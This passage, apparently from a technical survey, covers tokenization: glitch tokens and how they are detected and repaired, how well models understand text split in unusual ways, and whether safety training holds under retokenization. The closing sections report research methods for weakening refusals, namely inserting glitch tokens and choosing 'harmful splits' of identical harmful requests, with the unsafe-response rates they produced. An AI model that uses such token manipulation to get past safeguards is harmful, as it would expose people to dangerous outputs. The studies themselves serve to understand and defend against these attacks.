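Their completed training runs did not settle the question either, since the average loss in accuracy over all pairs could have been zero. Their pre-registered analysis found a clearer loss of 2.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6, but it excluded two pairs of runs in which training on the original tokens had gone badly. Training on the split tokens did better in both pairs, so excluding these pairs increased the estimated loss. Changing only the order of the training batches produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

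Stronger claims of harm lack a controlled comparison. verl's *Agent Loop*, documentation for a popular training framework, reports that PPO failed to converge when developers re-applied the chat template to the finished conversation, but it gives no data and describes the conclusion as open to investigation. vLLM says that drift leads to unstable training but only suggests a possible mechanism. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that the average log-probability gap between training and inference fell from 0.021 to 0.013, but they had fixed the tokens and the expert routing at the same time, so the routing fix could account for most of the drop.

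## What are glitch tokens, and why does training miss them?

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model handles abnormally, usually because its training data rarely contained them. Preserving the sampled tokens doesn't help if the model never learned what one of them means. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat this name in early 2023, it replied "distribute".

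### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding these tokens by accident. They had grouped the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary into clusters, most of which contained related words. But the token closest to a cluster's centre was often an unrelated string, such as " TheNitromeFan" or "cloneembedreportprint", and the same few strings recurred across runs. Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

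When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it usually stopped after the opening quotation mark or returned something else, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave evasive answers ("I can't hear you"), spelled out unrelated words, and once replied "You're a jerk". Some answers changed between attempts even at temperature 0, a setting at which the model should always pick its most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest.

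They then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary and gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374 of them. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group were mostly word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 model still behaved strangely.

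### Why a model barely learns some tokens

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and they often use different text for each. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several other glitch tokens are usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Such names can occur often enough in the tokenizer's data to be added to its vocabulary as single tokens. If the model is then trained on more carefully selected text, these tokens remain in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training data.

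What happens to an unseen token depends on two vectors. The model reads token $i$ through an input embedding $e_i$. It scores the token as a possible next token with an output vector $u_i$, whose product with the model's internal state $h$ gives the logit. For the usual training loss $L$, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, the gradient on the output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - c_i)\,h$$

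where $p_i$ is the token's predicted probability and $c_i$ is 1 if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. A token that is never correct has $c_i = 0$ at every step, so training only ever pushes its output vector away from $h$ and makes the token less likely. The input embedding gets no gradient at all unless the token occurs in the text. It keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step. As a result, the model has learned not to write the token and has learned nothing about reading it.

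Some models, including GPT-2, use one vector as both a token's input embedding and its output vector. In those models, updates to a glitch token's output vector also change its input embedding, but they still teach the model nothing about the token's meaning.

Land and Bartolo (2024) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*, because several of the models they tested share a tokenizer but were trained on different data. The table shows how many under-trained tokens they confirmed in each model.

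| Tokenizer | Model | Model's data compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Similar | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Less similar | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Less similar | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same dataset | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different | 178 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training method, but the pattern holds for both tokenizers.

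Byte-pair encoding also creates under-trained tokens even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same data. When it merges two tokens into a longer one, it keeps the shorter ones, so the vocabulary still contains " TheNitrome", an intermediate step towards " TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer produces " TheNitrome" only when "Fan" doesn't follow it, which may almost never happen. A single document can also add under-trained tokens to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one file that repeats a string of run-together Latin words to illustrate long variable names.

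### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo use these traces of missing updates to find suspects without running the model. If the input embeddings are separate from the output vectors, they look for the shortest embeddings. If the model uses one shared set of vectors, they start from entries that were certainly unused, such as placeholders, and average their vectors to get $u_{\text{ref}}$. They then measure how closely every other vector points in the same direction:

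$$\text{distance}_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A small distance is suspicious because training pushes all unused output vectors in roughly the same direction.

Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

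OLMo's public training data made it possible to check the method. The weight measurements closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Running the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary found 191 under-trained tokens, and testing only the top 2% of candidates found 175 of them. Across all the models, such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

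The tokenizer never produces some vocabulary entries, so these unreachable tokens can't cause trouble in ordinary use. Land and Bartolo find them by decoding each entry and encoding it again, the same check that identifies a canonical sequence. Cohere's Command R had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained.

The weights of commercial models are not public, but their tokenizers sometimes are. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer with several open models, which gave Land and Bartolo a list of candidate glitch tokens to test. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them.

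### Clusters, activations and gradients

Three other detection methods use different signals.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces GlitchHunter, which searches for glitch tokens using the fact that they tend to lie near each other in embedding space. It links each token's embedding to its nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests a sample of tokens from each. It keeps the clusters in which a sampled token fails and repeats the process until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking. The method is based on a study of 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

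*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines a model's internal activity as it reads a token. In Llama 2, this activity differed between glitch tokens and normal tokens, mostly in the later layers. The method tests a random tenth of the vocabulary, trains a simple classifier on the recorded activity, and uses it to flag suspected glitch tokens among the rest. It then confirms them with a repetition test.

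GlitchMiner, from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain when it has to repeat them. It measures the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction for one token $t_0$, then uses the gradient to estimate the entropy for 32 nearby tokens:

$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla_e H(t_0)^{\top}(e_t - e_{t_0})$$

It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. The estimate is reliable only for close neighbours, and searching the whole vocabulary at once worked much less well.

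| Method | Models | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 8 | 63.2% of glitch tokens found, 99.4% of reports correct |
| GlitchProber | 5 | 64.5% found, 100% of reports correct |
| GlitchMiner | 10 | 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 candidates, on average |

GlitchProber has perfect precision by design, because it reports only tokens that fail the test used to define glitch tokens. On GlitchProber's five test models, GlitchHunter found 26.5% of the glitch tokens and took an average of 473 minutes, while GlitchProber took 89.

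In the GlitchMiner study, Land and Bartolo's much simpler method came close to GlitchMiner, with 554 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 candidates, while GlitchHunter found 41. GlitchMiner's lead was largest on Llama 2 7B (319 to 100). On Llama 3.1 8B, GlitchMiner was behind after 1,000 candidates (568 to 664) and ahead after 2,000 (1,164 to 935). The weights therefore contain much of the information needed to find tokens that training missed.

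### How many glitch tokens are there?

The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. The table compares the four studies' results for Llama 2 7B. Land and Bartolo used the base model, and the other three studies used the chat version.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetitive prompt (639 suspects tested) | 20 |
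| Wu and colleagues | Failure to repeat the token in three different prompts (2,000 candidates tested) | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Failure to repeat the token, spell it or count its characters | about 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure to repeat the token in one kind of prompt | 6,425 |

Using only a repetition test, Zhang and colleagues found almost three times as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues found with three tasks. Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference, because Li and colleagues' prompts included the start of the answer.

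The looser definitions also include tokens that the model has seen often. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three popular fine-tuning datasets, so training can't have missed all of them. Their examples include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 could not spell correctly, but a model can have trouble spelling even common words because it reads them as whole tokens. They also counted GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a glitch symptom, although its safety training may have taught it to refuse.

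### Glitch tokens in 2026

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models on repetition, spelling and character counting. The table shows four of the models, with the share of glitch tokens that the paper's repair method fixed.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails any test | Fails repetition | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% | 85.0% |
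| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 89.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% | 7.9% | 83.0% |

These rates are far above Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, but they don't show that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy and included entries that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out. For Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama 3.1's, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4%.

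The evidence for glitch tokens in the leading commercial models is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite online reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report describes ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly, which could have causes other than a glitch token.

### Repairing a frozen model by splitting the token

Zhang and colleagues repaired about half of the glitch tokens in their five models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings of the affected tokens. GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and gives it the same text in different tokens. For example, one model treated the single token "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, although it is the name of an icon library. After GlitchPatch replaced the token with smaller pieces, the model described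 the library.

The obvious fix, deleting the merge that creates a glitch token, can also break normal tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 40.7% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the glitch token "rastructure" is also a step in building "Infrastructure". Without that merge, "Infrastructure" split into three tokens and failed too.

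GlitchPatch instead lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the glitch tokens. To prepare the replacements, it lists the ways to write each glitch token with normal ones, ranks them with a quick estimate and tests up to eight candidates. It gives each candidate $p$ for a glitch token $g$ the score

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

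where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of the 12 test questions that the replacement fixes, $m_+$ is the number the model already answered correctly, $N_{\text{reg}}$ is how many of those it now gets wrong, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally answered four questions correctly, and a split into three tokens fixes six others. The score is 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the split also breaks one of the four correct answers, the score falls to −0.005, below the minimum of 0.05, and GlitchPatch rejects it. An accepted replacement also has to pass separate checks with new questions.

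Averaged over the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced the failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. GlitchEdit repaired 58.4%, and the best competing method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.7%. GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens when they were tested on their own, but this follows from its design, because it replaces such a token only if it is on the list. In a more informative test, the models answered questions about normal words next to a repaired token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On practical tasks with glitch tokens in the input, such as copying text and completing names in code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

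Preparing the replacements took between 22 minutes and two hours on eight A100 processors. Developers have to repeat this whenever the model's weights or tokenizer change, including after feedback training. In use, the method added less than 0.1% to the average response time. It can't repair tokens that have no alternative split, which make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

### Why feedback training is unlikely to repair them

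Reinforcement learning changes a token's probability mainly when the policy samples it, and ordinary training has taught the policy not to sample glitch tokens. Suppose a glitch token has a probability of 1 in 100 million at each position. A training run with 100 million response tokens would sample it about once, and the response containing it might get a positive or negative advantage for reasons unrelated to the token.

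Even prompts that ask for the string may not help. Suppose the policy repeats it correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO samples eight responses per prompt. In 99.2% of groups, every response fails and gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

A glitch token in a prompt can still receive an update to its input embedding, because gradients from the response flow back through the prompt. But this requires prompts that contain the token and a reward that distinguishes better responses from worse ones. A reward model built from the same base model starts with the same under-trained embedding, so it may not recognise the string either. (Scoring every vocabulary entry, as Christian and colleagues did, shows which scores a reward model gives but not whether it learned the token's meaning.)

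The available evidence fits this argument. In the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one contributor compared an OpenAI base model with models tuned from it. When asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp", the base model often wrote "distribute" or "disperse", while ChatGPT wrote "distribute" very reliably. Tuning seems to have made the wrong answer more consistent without correcting it. This is an informal observation about one token, but Tang and colleagues also found thousands of failures in instruction-tuned models.

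Training a model directly on a task it fails can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repeating strings. The model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and its success rate on programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Mixing in ordinary training data might have prevented some of this damage.

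To prevent glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that represents the model's training data, processing the two datasets in the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

### Demonstrated failures and possible safety risks

Researchers have repeatedly shown that models fail to copy glitch tokens and give wrong answers about text that contains them. They have also recorded models responding to harmless requests with insults, though the published examples come from older GPT-3 models. These errors could spread if an agent copies a wrong name into a database query or a program, but the copying tests measure only whether the model reproduces the token correctly.

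The evidence on refusals is more limited. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens might help people get around a model's safeguards, but did not test this. Tang and colleagues tested it by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model. A judge model rated 23.4% of the responses unsafe, compared with 6.1% after GlitchPatch had replaced the tokens. The text of the requests was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the tokens. Because the glitch tokens were inserted deliberately, the result doesn't show how often they weaken refusals in ordinary use.

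## How well do models understand text that is split in unusual ways?

Replacing a glitch token with smaller pieces, as GlitchPatch does, works only if the model can understand a word from pieces it seldom or never saw together in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on ordinary text and found that it was surprisingly strong but varied a lot between models.

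### How much performance survives

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks without extra training. Each model got the same questions in canonical tokens, in a random split and in single characters. The researchers chose the random split with equal probability from all the ways to cut the canonical tokens into smaller ones. The table shows the average share of the canonical score that each model kept, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

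| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, characters | GSM8K: canonical / random / characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |

On multiple-choice tests, the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps can overstate how well it handles unusual splits, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with four options for most questions, OLMo 2's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its original accuracy, but only about a seventh of its advantage over guessing, which would score about 25%.

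Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, but some splits mattered far more than others. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured how well the OLMo 2 7B base model predicted a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, and 39.2% of the 526 splits lowered it. The worst split raised it by 4.02 nats, which made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

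### Tasks where another split helps

The canonical tokenization is not always the best for a task. Zheng and colleagues built four tests in which they expected spelling or digit grouping to matter, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Alternative split | Canonical accuracy (%) | Alternative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | Characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose initials form a given acronym | Characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
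| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Digits in threes from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100" + "000" + "0". Grouping from the right gives "1" + "000" + "000", with a boundary wherever a person would write a comma. This change nearly doubled arithmetic accuracy without any further training. The same model lost 24 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU when its input was split into single characters, so developers can't simply switch to finer splits everywhere.

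### How a model puts a word back together

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which update one vector, called a hidden state, for every token. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Researchers use the word detokenization for the process by which the early layers combine the pieces of a word. (It happens inside the network and has nothing to do with the tokenizer's decoding step.)

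In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that normally have their own token (for example, "cats" into "ca" + "ts") and checked which vocabulary entry's embedding was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. In Llama 2 7B, the closest entry was the one for the whole word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in 93.2% of cases in at least one layer.

Models rebuild a split word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of the word attends strongly to the earlier pieces, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. To test whether this vector matters, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" + "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words the model rebuilt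 fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

Detokenization also affected the model's answers. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked for the capitals, Llama 2 answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they deleted random outputs.

Whether a model can rebuild a split word depends on the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama 2 treats "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like the single token "advanced". But after "advance" + "d", which looks like a more natural split to a person, it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. For the fifth of split words that Llama 2 rebuilt best, its top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the unsplit word 78%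 of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

Busigin and Pinter also swapped parts of the computation between words. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" well from "po" + "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" + "or". They copied the second layer's attention output from a successful word into a failed one with the same last piece, which moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. Attention and the feed-forward network played the same roles in all twelve models they tested. The result changed smoothly when they scaled the feed-forward output up or down, which is evidence against the idea that the feed-forward network simply looks up stored words.

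### Reading one letter at a time

Text split into single characters is a harder test because the model has to identify which letters belong together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split this way and looked for the canonical tokens in their hidden states. They recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Removing the recovered words from the hidden states lowered accuracy sharply when the removal started in the early layers, but hardly at all when it started in the late ones.

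In one example, Yang and colleagues asked a model for the capital of France and stopped the letters of "France" from attending to each other. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, and "Rome" rose to 17%. The model still predicted capital cities, but could no longer reliably identify which country the question named.

This mechanism does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On ARC-Easy, a simpler science test, Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.3 points when the text was split into single characters, although Yang and colleagues could recover 54% of the tokens. Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8 points, even though they could recover 70%. Qwen may represent some words in a form that the method misses. Within a model family, larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy.

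### Do models treat odd splits as misspellings?

Models without instruction tuning write badly when responding to text split in unusual ways, even when they seem to understand it. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 everyday requests split into single characters. At best, 32% of the words in the responses were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Supervised fine-tuning on requests and responses produced most of the improvement.

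To find out which part of this training matters, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on altered versions of the data. With normal fine-tuning, 79% of the words the model wrote were on the list. Without the markers that separate the request from the response, only 7% were. When they kept the markers but replaced each request-response pair with a single response cut in two, 18% were. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate turn and need not continue the style of the request.

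Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that all these models recognise the words but take them for misspellings. Base models then continue the supposed mistakes, while tuned models answer fluently anyway. Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this:

| Test | Base model (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an oddly split word, correcting any typos | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Tell a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in an odd split (50% by guessing) | 48.2 | 55.8 |

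The first result is good evidence of comprehension. The second is weaker, because a model that couldn't do the task at all would also score about 50%. A control with a misspelled word and a correct word, both in canonical tokens, would show whether the model can do the task.

Detokenization and the misspelling account are compatible, because a model could rebuild a word and still represent it as unusual. Kaplan and colleagues found that typos were harder than odd splits for Llama 2, which recovered the intended word in some layer for 66% of words with a typo, compared with 93.2% of words that were only split. But a typo also removes information about the word, so this gap doesn't settle whether the misspelling account is right.

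A better experiment would use four versions of the same words, correct and misspelled, each in canonical and odd tokens. Researchers could train a classifier to detect misspellings from the hidden states for canonical text, then check whether it also flags correct words in odd splits. If removing that signal made a base model write fluently, this would strongly support the misspelling account. If the bad writing came mainly from words the model had failed to rebuild, incomplete detokenization would be the better explanation. The base model might also be imitating the short tokens and making mistakes because it has little practice writing letter by letter. The tokens in its responses would show whether it is imitating them.

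### What models learn in pretraining

Much of the ability to understand unusual splits develops before instruction tuning. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracked OLMo 2 7B through pretraining and measured how far splitting a programming problem into different tokens moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This distance shrank during training in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. The effect of typos changed in the same way, so part of the change may be a general tolerance of noisy input.

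They also showed the model a passage in an unusual split, told it that the same text would follow, and measured how well it predicted the second copy in its canonical tokenization. For the instruction-tuned model, the average loss fell from about 2.5 nats per token without the first copy to 0.06 with it. The benefit of the first copy had grown steadily over pretraining. The model can therefore match the two token sequences, though it could do so from spelling alone, without understanding the passage.

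Instruction tuning brought a further large improvement on programming problems, with both canonical and odd splits. These results are consistent with those of Zheng and colleagues if pretraining teaches a model to recognise the words and instruction tuning teaches it to respond normally.

Perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model understands unusually split text, because the model has to predict the splits as well as the text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a small model's perplexity rose from 30 on canonical text to 98 with mild changes to the splits and 475 with stronger ones. Pretraining on varied splits lowered perplexity with the stronger changes to 30 but raised it on canonical text to 53.

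### Why some languages need more tokens

If most of the text used to build a tokenizer is English, English words get most of the merges, and words in other languages stay split into small pieces. *BHARATI* (2026) cites an analysis by Petrov and colleagues in which GPT tokenizers used 3 to 15 times as many tokens for equivalent text in languages other than English. Text in languages missing from the tokenizer's training data ended up almost entirely as single bytes. A Bengali letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, so without merges a five-letter word would need 15 tokens.

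Models use more of their early layers to rebuild words that are split into more pieces. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on English, Llama 2 had mostly rebuilt two-piece words by layer 2, but six-piece words took until layer 6. A language with little text in the tokenizer's data often has little in the model's training data too, so the model also has fewer examples from which to learn how to put that language's words together.

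### Robustness outside English

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the comparison in 27 languages and on six tasks. The table shows the average relative performance loss.

| Model | Random split | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

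Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much here as in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the tasks differed. Losses were generally smaller in English and other widely used languages than in languages such as Basque and Hungarian.

Odd splits usually make the input longer, which could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the multilingual ARC test with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. The average drop over 24 languages was 2.8 points, compared with 7 to 18 points for unrestricted splits, depending on the model. Moving the boundaries hurts accuracy in some languages even when the length hardly changes. Length may not explain all of the difference between restricted and unrestricted splits, because the restricted splits also leave more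 of the original tokens intact.

A small drop can also mean that the test barely changed the input. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations, compared with about $10^{60}$ under Gemma's tokenizer. When Gujarati text was split into single characters, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.8%, and Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen looks more robust, but Gemma was more accurate with the canonical tokenization, which is normally used for users' text.

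Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the amount of training data in each language. Within a language, questions with more tokens per word were more vulnerable to a new split, but this relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian than in English and Chinese.

They also fine-tuned Qwen on English questions in many different splits, which raised its accuracy on random splits, averaged across languages, from 71.8% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the same questions repeated equally often in canonical tokens gave 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. The relative loss from a random split stayed at about 8.6%, so the model became better at the task but no less sensitive to the split.

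Benchmark accuracy measures only whether a model can still work out the right answer. A model may understand a request in both its usual split and an unusual one, yet respond differently to each. For example, Jain and colleagues found programming problems that OLMo 2 solved only in an unusual split. Wolf and colleagues likewise point out that a model that understands a harmful request in unusual tokens will not necessarily refuse it.

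## Does safety training still hold when the same text is split differently?

Splitting the same request into different tokens can make a model less likely to refuse it. Wolf and colleagues tested this with 200 harmful requests on the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. The model gave no unsafe responses with canonical tokens, but it gave unsafe responses to 40% of the requests with splits that the researchers chose because they weaken refusals. The text was identical, so the difference comes from the tokens alone.

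The true figure is probably lower than 40%, because the judge model labelled too many responses unsafe. A person checked 56 responses it had labelled unsafe and agreed with 39 of the labels (70%). The rest were mostly refusals or answers to a different question. A second judge gave lower rates for every model but ranked the models almost identically.

### What probes find in the hidden state

To see what changes inside the model, Wolf and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's hidden states. For a hidden state $h$, a refusal probe computes

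$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. If such a simple formula can separate harmful from harmless requests, the hidden state must contain that distinction in an accessible form.

The researchers trained a refusal probe and a topic probe on OLMo 2's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using only canonical tokens. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, including fraud and malware. They then applied both probes, without retraining, to 63 new harmful requests. The random splits in the table added as many tokens to each request as the harmful splits did.

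| Tokenization | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits, same number of added tokens | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Harmful splits | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits made the refusal probe miss four in ten harmful requests. The harmful splits made it miss another 18 of the 63, so it labelled most of the harmful requests harmless. The topic probe also got worse when the text was in smaller pieces, but it still scored well above the 35% it would get by always choosing the largest group. Its results under random and harmful splits differed by only one request, though a sample of 63 could hide a small effect.

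A model can keep the topic and lose the refusal signal because the two probes measure different directions in the hidden state. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for how strongly the request is about fraud and one for how strongly it calls for refusal. If splitting the text differently moves the state from (3, 2) to (2.5, −1), the topic score changes little, but the refusal score becomes negative and the probe's probability for "harmful" falls from 0.88 to 0.27.

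Refusal may be more fragile because safety training is much shorter than pretraining and normally uses text split in the canonical way. Pretraining exposes a model to word fragments in many different contexts, which helps it understand unusual splits. Wolf and colleagues connect their result to this general pattern, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. The choice of splits also contributes, because an unsafe answer has to address the request, so the splits that produce unsafe answers tend to leave the topic readable.

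### Is the refusal signal the cause?

A probe shows only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the hidden states directly. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a refusal direction, then added it while the model answered the 80 requests on which harmful splits had produced unsafe responses. The model refused 78.7% of them, and only 5% of the responses were unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same length left 92.5% of the responses unsafe.

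The model can therefore still refuse when the signal is present, but harmful splits prevent the signal from appearing. Adding the direction does not work as a defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests.

It is less certain whether harmful splits erase the signal or move it to a different direction. Wolf and colleagues argue that they erase it, because a refitted probe did no better. But they refitted the probe on canonical prompts, which for the untrained model gives the same probe again. Training a probe on oddly split prompts would be a better test.

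Testing a model with canonical tokenization doesn't show which requests are vulnerable either. In an earlier run of the experiment, how strongly the model refused under canonical tokenization predicted the outcome under harmful splits no better than chance.

### Refusal depends on a few response tokens

The model also uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict the first token of its reply. That token matters a great deal for refusals. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), safety-trained models differ from their base models almost only in the first few tokens of a response.

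*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training would have this effect. Once a reply begins with "I'm sorry, but", even a base model will probably continue with a refusal, so training has little left to change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

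Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the vocabulary entries that matter most, which they call safety tokens. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and measured how much more probability it gave each entry than its base model did, averaged over all positions. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these are ordinary words, so their importance depends on where they occur.

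They then changed the logits of the top 50 safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and measured the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response.

| Change | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise each logit by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens entirely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

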